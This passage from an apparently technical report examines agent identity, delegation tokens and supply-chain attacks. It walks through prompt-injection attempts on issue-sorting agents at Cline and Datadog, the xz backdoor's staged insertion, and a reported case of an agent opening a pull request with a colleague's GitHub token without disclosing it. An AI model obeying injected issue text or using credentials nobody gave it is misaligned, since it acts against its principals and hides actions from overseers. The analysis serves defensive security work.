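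An agent in this position is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. A coding agent is easier to confuse because any text it reads could act as an instruction.

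This makes the hijacked agent the hardest of the four cases for anyone checking credentials. As in the 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, the token, the agent and the user it works for are all genuine, and only the instruction comes from outside. The measures that help elsewhere have little to act on:

- A passkey is no obstacle, because nobody needs to log in as the user.
- A short-lived token is valid while the agent is working, which is when the attack happens.
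- Attested hardware could at most confirm that the expected software was running, which it was.
- Revoking the token stops the agent for the moment, but the next malicious issue can steer it again with a new one.

Limiting what the agent may do works better because it does not depend on detecting the attack. On 27 February 2026 an account named hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, opened two issues in the main repository of the monitoring company Datadog. They contained instructions for the agent that sorts Datadog's issues, such as to add a label to every open issue. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper (2026) report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the agent recognised both attempts and carried on with its normal work, and that a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

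A few hours earlier, the same account had broken into a workflow in another Datadog repository by hiding a command in a file name. Datadog's AI code review system flagged both malicious pull requests, but a script in the workflow still ran the command, and the account pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. The account could not change the main branch because Datadog requires pull requests there, and the workflow could not create or approve them.

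A model's ability to recognize an attack is not reliable enough on its own. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. Anyone can make 100 attempts by opening 100 issues. At the time, more than 10,000 public workflows used the same Claude component as Cline and Datadog.

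Logs are more useful here than in the other cases because an agent's session log can include the text it read just before acting, while a person's reasons for an action leave no record. An investigator with that log can often find the foreign instruction, though only after the damage is done.

### What a touch proves

Vendors of hardware keys offer another safeguard, in which an agent must wait for a person to touch a key before it takes an important action. In March 2026, Yubico (2026), which makes the YubiKey, described the resulting signature as proof that "a specific, physically present human approved a specific action". When the company released new firmware for this purpose in July, Tech Times went further, writing that the touch proves "a human consciously authorized that specific action".

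The key itself does much less. It receives some data, usually a hash, waits for a touch, and signs. An ordinary YubiKey has no screen, so the person cannot read on the device what it is about to sign. The signature shows that somebody touched the key while the request was waiting. To get from there to approval, four more things have to be true:

1. The person who touched the key was its holder.
2. The computer displayed the same thing that the key signed.
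3. The holder read it.
4. The holder understood what it would do.

A PIN or fingerprint is good evidence that the right person is present. But if malware controls the display, that person may not see what they are really approving. The code that attackers put into Junon's packages changed the destination of cryptocurrency payments while the wallet's screen still looked correct, so users signed a different transaction from the one they thought they were approving.

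One of Yubico's designs deals with this by sending the request over a separate channel. In Wordtext's example, the approver sees "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and then touches the key. The touch is strong evidence of approval if the message comes from the payment system rather than the agent, because the approver has only the amount and the recipient to approve.

With a code change, an accurate signing request may not show everything the signer is approving. Suppose Alice's agent prepares a commit that changes 400 lines, with a backdoor on line 312 and a message saying that it updates a date format. The request could show the correct message and commit hash, and Alice could touch her security key to approve it without having seen the backdoor. If the agent commits thirty times a day, she will probably stop reading even the messages. Nobody could tell her signature from one she made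 after an hour of careful review.

Requiring a touch for each signature still limits what an attacker or an agent can do. Neither can sign while the key's holder is away, and a program cannot publish hundreds of packages in an hour. A project that wants evidence of review needs a second person to read the change, or at least a rule that Alice must open each file before she can sign, though she may still miss the problem.

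### The xz backdoor

Everything so far assumes that an account's rightful holder would object to the attack. In the xz case, the attacker was the rightful holder. xz is a compression format, and many parts of Linux systems use its library, liblzma. The project's original maintainer, Lasse Collin, had worked on it for more than a decade, mostly alone and without pay.

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small patch to the project's mailing list. More followed, all apparently harmless even in retrospect. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what came next from public records. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin took too long to accept Jia Tan's patches, and in May a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied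 that Collin should hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

These complainers' addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented them. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and by March 2023 was building releases. Jia Tan also became a contact for bug reports and arranged to receive the findings of Google's automated testing service.

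In June 2023 someone using the name "Hans Jansen", who also has no other trace online, contributed a feature that lets the library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The feature made the library slightly faster, and the later backdoor used it to get in. Jia Tan then switched the feature off in Google's tests.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor to the repository, concealed in files that looked like damaged archives for testing the decompressor. Version 5.6.0 followed a day later. The backdoor reached users in three stages:

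1. The downloadable source archive included a build script that was not in the Git repository. When someone built a Debian or Red Hat package from the archive, the script extracted the code from the test files and added it to liblzma.
2. Some Linux distributions modify sshd, the program that accepts remote logins, so that it loads liblzma indirectly.
3. Inside sshd, the code replaced the function that checks RSA signatures. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

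The code caused errors in a memory-checking tool, and on 9 March Jia Tan released 5.6.1 with a purported fix. Hans Jansen returned to ask Debian to adopt it. On 28 March Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, traced slow logins on his test system to the backdoor. They took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems, and Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

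A signature check did not detect the backdoor in xz. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's page on the incident, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored archives. Fedora had held Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, and the signatures apparently matched it. Persson, discussing this on a Fedora mailing list, could not tell whether the attacker had planned everything for a long time or had stolen an honest developer's key. The signature would have been the same either way, but Freund thought theft less likely because of the committer's behaviour, which included taking part in discussions about the supposed fixes for several weeks.

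Passkeys, short-lived tokens and touch confirmation would not have hindered Jia Tan, who would have used all of them correctly. Revocation helped only after the backdoor was discovered, when GitHub suspended the account. A release delay of one or three days would have expired long before that discovery, which came 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0. Linux distributions had some protection because they test new versions for months before including them in a stable release.

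Building from the repository would have changed more, because the test files were harmless without the build script, and that script was never in Git. If distributions had accepted only archives that an automated build had made from the public source, Jia Tan would have had to commit the script where others could read it, though someone would still have had to review it. A rule that two people must approve each change might have forced Collin to do that, but he was overworked, and one of the invented contributors could eventually have become the second approver.

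Przymus and Durieux examined xz's commits, messages and GitHub activity, and conclude that behaviour like Jia Tan's is often indistinguishable from that of a keen and capable volunteer. Much of Jia Tan's work was documentation and translation, some of which Jia Tan seems to have produced with automatic tools. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches under that name across several projects. Only eight of the commits to xz were malicious.

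Language models can now produce, at very little cost, the kind of contributions that earn trust, so an impostor no longer needs much patience. Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated contributions to the tool instead of the person, so that people don't earn trust from them. This would work for honest contributors, but an impostor like Jia Tan would not mention the tool.

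## What an agent credential identifies

Crediting automated work to the tool, as Przymus and Durieux propose, requires a way to name the tool. Several groups want to give agents their own credentials, but they disagree about what a credential should name. Suppose Bob asks a coding agent to fix a bug in Alice's library, and the agent opens a pull request. "The agent" could mean the language model, the program around it, the session that did the work, the company that ran the session, or Bob.

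### Five things an agent identity can name

| Thing named | In Bob's case | Typical identifier | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chose each step | A version name, or a hash of its weights (the numbers learned in training) | When the developer retrains or replaces it |
| Software around the model | The harness, its standing instructions and its tools | A version number, or a hash of the configuration | With every update or edit |
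| Instance | The session that fixed the bug | A session or process number | With every new session |
| Operator | The vendor whose servers ran the agent, or Bob if he ran it on his laptop | A domain name or an organisation's certificate | Rarely |
| Principal | Bob, or his employer | A user account | Rarely |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly distinguish the model, the agent (a configured deployment), the workload (a running process) and the delegated identity (authority that comes from a person or organisation). They warn that confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. In their view, most of the vulnerabilities are in the configured deployment, because an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse tools without changing the model. The model is also hard for an outsider to check. Its developer may publish a model card describing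 its training and intended use, but nothing cryptographic connects that card to the running model.

What a credential should identify depends on how it will be used. Someone claiming damages needs to know the operator and the principal. A service needs to identify the instance to stop a malfunctioning agent, and the software or the model to find every user of a version with a known weakness. Alice may only need to know that an agent wrote the change, so that she can ask for another reviewer.

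### IDs from the company that runs the agent

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose that the deployer, a company that runs an AI system for its users, issue an ID for each instance. By an instance they mean one user's history of interaction with a system, which is roughly one chat session. The identifier has two parts:

system_identifier:instance_identifier

All sessions of one system share the system part of the ID, but the instance part is unique to Bob's session. The ID also contains or links to attributes, and they tentatively suggest three: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or that it started. They don't include Bob's name, and think a user's identity may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, for example when a company's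 agent works with critical infrastructure.

Before Alice can rely on such an ID, four conditions have to hold:

1. The ID reached her unchanged.
2. The vendor really issued it.
3. It belongs to the session that opened this pull request.
4. She trusts the vendor.

An encrypted connection protects the change in transit, and the vendor's signature shows who issued the ID. Tying the ID to the right session is harder in open source because pull requests are public. An attacker could copy a genuine signed ID from Bob's pull request into a malicious one, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. They propose binding the ID cryptographically to the agent's output. With Git, the vendor could put the ID inside the commit and sign the commit, so that nobody could move the ID to a different commit.

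An authentic ID can still contain wrong information, for instance when documentation is not updated along with the system. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits to address this problem.

The scheme assumes a deployer. If Bob runs the harness on his laptop, the vendor sees the text that passes through its model, but Bob's machine creates the commit. If he runs the model there too, there is no vendor. For users without a deployer, Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites automatically. The service could confirm that Bob controls a key, but it would have to rely on his claim about which model he used.

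### Workload identity

The token that GitHub gave Alice's build job was a workload identity. Companies issue similar identities to programs inside their own systems, often with SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard. A SPIFFE identifier has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`, where the trust domain is a set of systems under one authority and the path names a program within it. A program gets its credential in four steps:

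1. A provisioning service collects information about the program and the machine, such as where it is running and how someone deployed it.
2. The service checks this against the operator's policy.
3. If the check succeeds, it issues a short-lived credential containing the identifier. Most formats also tie the credential to a key that only this program should hold.
4. The program uses the credential to authenticate to other services, and renews it before it expires.

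Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes people from AWS, OpenAI and the identity company Okta, apply this to agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They define an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools, and call their design the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one member of the group explains that new proposals kept reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles that large systems already used. The group saw this as "an assembly gap" and set out to combine existing standards.

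AIMS requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID. Credentials must expire, and the draft rejects fixed API keys because anyone holding one can use it and the key does not identify anyone. The language model must never have access to the credentials. This stops an injected instruction from making the model leak a credential, but the instruction can still get the harness to use one on the attacker's behalf.

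When an agent acts for a user, its access token names both in separate fields. An invented token for Bob's agent, with plain words in place of some codes, might contain:

```
{
  "client_id": "spiffe://vendor/coding-agent/7f3a",
  "sub": "bob",
  "aud": "code-hosting service",
  "scope": "open pull requests",
  "exp": "14:05 UTC"
}
```

Here `client_id` is the agent, `sub` is the user, and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. If the agent used Bob's login, the service could identify only Bob. AIMS also requires logs to record the agent and user identifiers with each action and decision, so an investigator could later distinguish Bob's actions from his agent's.

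The token does not identify the model, which AIMS treats as an outside service that the agent calls, much like a database. Otsuka and colleagues describe a more general limit, that a workload credential "authenticates the container and not the content". The credential shows that a known process is making the request, but not what that process will do next.

Open source projects also have a harder time judging the issuer. Inside one company, the same organisation issues the credentials and checks them, but Alice would be checking a credential from a trust domain she may never have heard of, and anyone can set one up. A valid credential from an unknown domain would be about as useful to her as valid provenance from an unknown repository.

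### Credentials that strangers can check

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials are meant for parties with no earlier relationship. A DID points to a document listing its holder's public keys, so the holder can prove control of the DID by signing with one of them. A verifiable credential is a statement about someone or something, signed by an issuer, for example that a person works for a company.

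KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) uses both. Vouched, an identity-verification company, developed it and gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, in March 2026. Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, explain that an agent presents three proofs with a request:

| Proof | Form | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent this is | A DID | Whoever controls the agent's key |
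| Who the user is | A verifiable credential linking the person to the request | An issuer that the service accepts |
| What the agent may do | A credential listing the permitted actions | The user |

Keisner and Hobbs compare this to a power of attorney, which a title company can accept from a lawyer it has never met. But the title company accepts the document because a notary whom the law recognises checked the client's identity, whereas KYA-OS leaves each service to decide which issuers it will accept. Verifying such a credential shows only that the hub, the system that issued it, signed the statement it contains. A service that relies on the statement must still trust that it is true, although Vouched's *Your agent has a token can it prove why* claims that "You're not trusting the hub's word", because the service verifies the mathematics.

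KYA-OS has three conformance levels. Level 1 lets a service start with ordinary login tokens and a basic decentralized identifier (DID). Level 2 requires the service to verify the DID and the delegation at each request and to support revocation. Level 3 adds full credential management and an audit trail that nobody can alter.

*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) describes what an agent's record might contain. Each agent has a key pair, and its DID document gives the public key and a "controller", the organisation responsible for the agent. The local identity file adds a type, such as "claude" or "gpt", and a list of capabilities. The draft forbids using the type for security decisions because an agent can claim any type. The TanStack attacker's commit, which listed "claude" as its author, shows why this rule is needed.

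The identifier consists of a fixed prefix and the first eight hexadecimal characters of the public key's hash, which allows only 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, values. An attacker could generate keys until one matched a given agent's identifier, which should take a good computer hours. Two agents would probably share an identifier by chance once there were about 77,000 agents. An impostor would fail to log in because the draft's login procedure compares the full public key, but a log entry containing only the identifier could refer to either agent.

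### Signed web requests and bot accounts

Web Bot Auth, a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, works on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). The design builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The bot's operator publishes a public key, the bot signs its requests with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

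The signature identifies the operator, or whichever of its services holds the key. This lets a website admit one company's agent and refuse programs that merely use its name. The signature does not identify the user, the session or the model.

Bot accounts on code platforms work similarly, except that the platform vouches for the account. GitHub's Copilot agent has one account for all its users, but its commits carry more information than the account does. The author line, the signature, the co-author line and the link to the session log identify the software, the operator, the principal and the instance, leaving out only the model. This works because one company controls every part of it, so it would not work for an agent that Bob runs on his own laptop.

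### Four hard cases

Each scheme has to decide what counts as the same agent, and the answers differ most in unusual cases.

| Case | Chan and colleagues' ID | Workload identity under AIMS | Shared bot account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a sub-agent | New ID, linked to the parent's | New identifier if the operator runs the sub-agent as a separate workload | Same account |
| The model changes mid-task | New system part | Same identifier | Same account |
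| Two copies have the same memory | Two IDs, linked to their common ancestor | Depends on how the operator assigns identifiers | Same account |
| One service has thousands of users | A separate ID for each session | Agent and user in separate fields | Same account for everyone |

Coding agents often start sub-agents, for example one to read documentation and another to write tests. Chan and colleagues use the example of a scam to show why links between parent and child agents are useful. A user's agent starts several sub-agents at different companies that each make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone service records their IDs, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and the user. But a user can break the link by copying the first session's text into a new session by hand.

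Under AIMS, whether sub-agents can be told apart depends on how the operator builds the system. If they run inside the parent's process, they will probably use its credential and appear as one agent. This makes little difference to Alice when she reviews a pull request, but an investigator who wants to know which sub-agent read a malicious issue would need the session log.

Changing an agent's model can alter its behaviour even if everything else stays the same. An agent might switch to a cheaper model when the better one is busy. According to figures quoted by Hamsen and colleagues, switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to the older Sonnet 4.5 would nearly double the risk of a successful prompt injection. Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, the system part of the ID would change, and a service could then apply stricter rules. A workload identifier would not change because the model is not part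 of the workload. AIMS allows extra attributes in a credential, so an operator could add the model's name, but the service would have to trust the operator to report it correctly.

Copies complicate any scheme that identifies instances. If a deployer saves Bob's session and he reloads it later, Chan and colleagues suggest keeping the old ID, because the session's earlier incidents may explain its later behaviour. If a conversation splits into two branches, they want each branch to have a new ID. Reloading the same saved session twice fits both cases, and keeping the old ID each time would give two active agents the same ID. A deployer can prevent this if both copies run on its servers, but not if Bob copies the files to another machine. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an instance to particular hardware.

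The link between copies is useful when something goes wrong. If Bob's agent has stored a malicious instruction in its memory, both copies have it, and blocking only the one that misbehaved leaves the other running.

When thousands of users share one account, Alice can't block the account to stop one abusive person without blocking everybody else. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft from an Anthropic employee, addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent an opaque identifier (one that means nothing to outsiders) and never gives that identifier to another agent. Each customer has a separate issuer that signs for its agents. A service could then block one agent or one customer. Not reusing identifiers avoids the problem that trusted publishing had with old GitHub usernames.

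### What is running and what is still a draft

| System | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Running widely, mostly for ordinary programs |
| Copilot's account and signed commits | Running on GitHub, with signatures since April 2026 |
| Signed web requests | In use by some agents while the IETF group works on a standard |
| KYA-OS | One reported commercial use, while the specification is still changing |
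| AIMS | IETF working group draft |
| Workload Authorization Grant, OpenA2A AIP | Individual drafts that no IETF group has adopted |
| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Research proposal |

The report of KYA-OS in use comes from Keisner and Hobbs, who work for Vouched and mention one online shop that used "KYA-OS-aligned tooling" to let agents buy things for customers. A DIF task force is refining the specification and building prototypes, and DIF's *Trusted AI Agents* lists a reference implementation among the group's projects. A press release, 01net's *Vouched and the Decentralized Identity Foundation Launch KYA-OS*, reports nearly 10,000 visitors to the protocol's web pages in four months, which measures interest more than use.

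Most organisations are not yet choosing between these. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

AIMS has advanced further than most descriptions suggest. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. The IETF's page for *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* shows that the WIMSE working group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the draft, so the text can still change a good deal, and it may never become a published IETF document.

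The IETF also has a group for OAuth, the standard that AIMS uses for access tokens. Its new charter, from June 2026, explicitly included agents that act for users, according to another draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). The two groups held a joint session at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they discussed what an OAuth client identifier refers to, because the standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. So that question was still open among the people writing the standards. Participants also held an exploratory session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority.

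NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a demonstration project and requests comments. Its questions include what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether the identity should depend on particular hardware, software or organisations. It considers standards including SPIFFE and OAuth. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk, reports over 600 formal responses.

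A NIST blog series followed. One post, based on those comments, covers current practices that create security problems for agents, many of which NIST says have troubled identity management for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues, appeared as the second post on 27 October. The series offers design guidance and does not set a mandatory standard.

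For open source, the project's scope matters more than its stage. NIST intends to start with agents inside enterprises, possibly including those that develop and deploy software, and may cover external agents from untrusted sources later. A stranger's agent that opens a pull request is in the second group, so the project will help Bob's employer manage its agents before it helps Alice judge them.

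### Whether a name helps Alice decide

Flanagan objects to agent identifiers because knowing which software made a request tells her "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Cline's issue-sorting agent is an example of this problem. A malicious issue title redirected the agent, and even a perfect identifier would have been the same before and after.

One reply is that the identifier was never meant to settle the matter, since in AIMS the service considers the agent, the user and the permitted actions together and applies its own policy. That describes the design fairly, but it also means the identifier contributes little to the decision.

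Another response is to attach a reputation to the name. OpenA2A AIP computes a trust score from nine weighted factors, none of which the agent may report itself. Successful verification counts for 25%, uptime for 15% and completed actions for 15%. An agent with full marks on these three factors and zero on the rest would score 0.55, before any deductions for specific violations. The draft would still give that agent limited, monitored access, because it blocks only agents that score below 0.25. Unusual behaviour, the most likely sign that someone has redirected an agent, counts for 3%, and active security alerts count for 15%. The score would therefore respond slowly to an attack like the one on Cline, which needed only a single action.

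Identifiers are more useful after an incident. If an agent floods several services with faulty requests, each service can revoke the agent's token for that service, but the agent can keep sending requests to others. With a shared ID, all of the services can report the same instance to the deployer, which can shut it down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer may not respond, and that services could sometimes alert the user instead.

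A name can also determine which rules apply. At the highest level of SLSA's Source Track, for example, a change from an agent's own account needs one more human approval than a trusted person's own change. Alice can apply this rule without knowing whether the agent is good, as long as the account is honestly declared to be an agent's.

### What an identifier reveals about people

The other objection concerns privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can recognise the same agent, they can combine what each has learned about the person behind it. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies tracking people across websites, and add that companies or political actors could use the identifier to influence a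 person's agent.

Software companies face a slightly different risk, because their agents report bugs and propose fixes in the projects the companies depend on. If all those reports carried one lasting identifier for the company, an outsider could list the components the company uses, including those with known flaws, and attack it through them.

This risk is hard to remove without losing some of the benefit. Chan and colleagues argue that an ID improves on an API token partly because it identifies the agent across services, but this also makes tracking possible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a research agenda, lists these questions as open: when an ID should link to user information, whether someone who has an identifier may contact the agent, and how to stop attackers from using IDs to target particular agents.

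Several designs reduce the exposure. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens that only one service will accept and that contain as little personal information as possible. They also suggest opaque tokens, which a service can interpret only by asking the issuer. But they want identifiers to be stable enough for auditors to trace an agent across services, and they require exactly one for each agent. This makes it harder to use the natural protection against tracking, which is to give each service a different pseudonym and let only the operator match them up.

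KYA-OS is weaker on this point because an agent must prove both who the user is and what the user permits. Flanagan notes that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A shop may need a customer's name and address, but Alice can review a bug fix without knowing who Bob is.

Leaving the user's name out of the credential shifts the privacy risk to the deployer, which probably still keeps a record of which account started each session. Chan and colleagues note that thieves could steal that record or a government could demand it. However, a vendor that bills Bob for his sessions presumably has much of this information already.

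Commits create a further problem because they are public and permanent. A token that expires in five minutes is of little use for tracking someone the next day, but an identifier in a commit stays in every copy of the repository. A sensible rule would be to put a new, meaningless identifier in each task's commits and have the operator keep the record that links it to Bob. Alice could then report a harmful change to the operator and ask it to stop that session, but she could not use the identifier to look up the other work Bob's agents had done.

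## Acting on someone else's authority

Alice can use an identifier to find out which agent opened a pull request, but not whether Bob allowed it to. For that she needs delegation, in which a principal gives an agent limited authority in a form that others can check. Many coding agents simply use the person's own token instead.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. OAuth lets a user authorise one service to use their account at another, and Token Exchange is an extension for swapping one token for a different one. If A impersonates B, A has B's rights in some context, and a service that receives the token cannot distinguish the two. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, so the service can see that A is acting for B and the record shows both parties. Either kind of token can be broad or narrow, short-lived or long-lived.

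### Why agents borrow the user's token

An agent on Bob's laptop inherits his credentials without any setup, but delegation requires the agent to have its own credential. In Token Exchange, a program that presents only Bob's token can get only an impersonation token. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that the standard OAuth flows also have no step for a user to approve a particular agent.

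Some organisations instead give the agent a service account, an account made for a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual faults of such accounts: developers put long-lived credentials into configuration files, and nobody reviews the permissions afterwards. The log also shows the agent but not the person who asked for the work.

If Bob's agent opens and merges a pull request with his token, the code host records that Bob did both. Nobody can later list the agent's changes, require another reviewer for its work, or block it without cancelling a token that Bob also uses. Bob cannot show that a bad merge was not his own.

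An agent may even use a token that nobody gave it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that opened a pull request with a colleague's GitHub token and did not tell the user whose identity it had used. Under the audit's rules, this is a violation even if the agent discloses it afterwards, the deadline is real and the colleague would obviously have agreed. The contrasting example in the rules is an agent that changes its mind, deletes the colleague's credential from Git's settings and reports that it is stuck.

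### One repository for one hour

Suppose Alice has made Bob a co-maintainer, so he can merge changes and publish releases. He wants his coding agent to fix a bug, and to let it only read the repository and open pull requests between 14:00 and 15:00. If the code host accepts tokens from Token Exchange, this takes four steps:

1. Bob logs in to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and receives a token for himself. Its `may_act` field names the agent as a party that may act for him.
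2. The agent authenticates with its own credential, such as a workload identity, and receives its own token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the server, Bob's as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It also names the code host as the audience and lists the scope, meaning the permissions it wants.
4. The server checks both tokens, compares the agent with the `may_act` field, applies its own policy and issues a new token.

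In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "authorisation server",
  "aud": "code host",
  "sub": "bob",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "scope": "alice/dates:read alice/dates:open-pr",
  "exp": "15:00 UTC"
}
```

Here `sub` is the principal and `act` is the agent. Each service defines its own scope strings, so this works only if the code host has one for a single repository. When the agent tries to open a pull request, the host should check that:

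1. an authorisation server it trusts signed the token
2. the token names this host as its audience and has not expired
3. the scope covers opening pull requests in alice/dates
4. Bob still has that right himself
5. the request meets any special rules for agents, such as a second reviewer.

A request to merge fails the third check, and a request at 15:01 fails the second. If the agent had left out its own token during the exchange, the new token would have been the same except for the missing `act` field. The first four checks would have given the same results, and the host would have recorded the pull request as Bob's.

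The audience field stops the agent from skipping the exchange, because Bob's first token is for the authorisation server and the code host should reject it. Authorisation servers have to check audiences too. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) reports that the most common misconfiguration is to check the user's token for the address of the service the agent wants to reach, although the agent's application received the token.

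The delegation token authenticates the request but does not become part of the commit, so Alice will see the agent's name only if the host displays it. Tokens also differ in which field identifies the agent. AIMS uses `client_id`, while *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) uses `act.sub`, with `client_id` for the registered application and `sub` for the principal.

The four steps don't guarantee that Bob himself chose one repository and one hour. The agent requests the scope, and the server's policy determines what it gets. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, adds Bob's consent. The application sends him to the authorisation server with the agent's identifier in a `requested_actor` field, and the server can show him the application, the agent and the requested permissions. If he agrees, the server issues a temporary code, which leads to a token only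 if the agent proves that it is the one he approved. However, the consent screen is optional, and an agent that controls Bob's browser could click the approve button itself. The draft expired in February 2026.

### A sub-agent with fewer rights

At 14:20 the coding agent starts a second agent to study the existing tests. This one needs only to read the code for ten minutes. A second exchange, with the coding agent's token as the subject token, can produce:

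```
{
  "aud": "code host",
  "sub": "bob",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "alice/dates:read",
  "exp": "14:30 UTC"
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous one. The standard forbids services from using previous actors in access decisions, so a host that has blocked the coding agent is not allowed to refuse the test agent because the coding agent was a previous actor.

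For a chain to be safe, each party's rights *R* and expiry time *e* must stay within those of the party before it:

*R*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *R*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *e*ᵢ

The example meets both conditions, but only because the agents asked for suitable tokens and the server issued them. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes, a client may receive more rights than an intermediary in the chain held. The test agent could get permission to merge because Bob has it, even though the coding agent never had it. The nested `act` fields record the original chain, so *AIP* (2026) goes too far in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of it. But the standard lets the server decide whether to include both parties, so the record may be missing in practice.

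*AIP* prefers tokens that the holder can narrow without asking the server, an idea it credits to macaroons, a token format from 2014. A macaroon uses a keyed hash, HMAC, with a secret *K* that only the service and the issuer know:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "only alice/dates")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "read only")

The coding agent gives the test agent the list of restrictions and *t*₂, but keeps *t*₁. Nobody can work backwards from *t*₂ to *t*₁, so the test agent can add a restriction but not remove one. The service checks a macaroon by recomputing the hashes from *K*, so any service that can check one can also forge one. *AIP* describes macaroons as suitable only where everyone who checks them is trustworthy.

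Public-key signatures avoid this problem. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a central policy engine signs the first token and each delegating agent signs the next:

| Holder | Signer | Rights in alice/dates | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Policy engine | Read, open pull requests | 15:00 |
| Test agent | Coding agent | Read | 14:30 |

The verifier starts with the test agent's token and works back. At each link it checks that the signature is valid, that the rights stay within the parent's, and that no one has revoked the link. Finally, it checks the policy engine's signature on the first token. If the test agent adds a right to merge, the chain is invalid. An explicit rule must also allow one type of agent to delegate to the other, up to a maximum depth. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts the chain earlier, with the agent's developer, so a later mistake in an operator's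 policy cannot add rights that the developer's signed limits exclude.

Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, writes the whole check as a function:

Verify(*C*, *π*, Δ, *P*, *S*) → true or false

*C* is the set of credentials, *π* the proof that the agent controls them, Δ the chain of delegations, *P* the verifier's policy and *S* the current revocation information. The policy includes the roots the verifier trusts, so a valid chain from an unknown server still fails.

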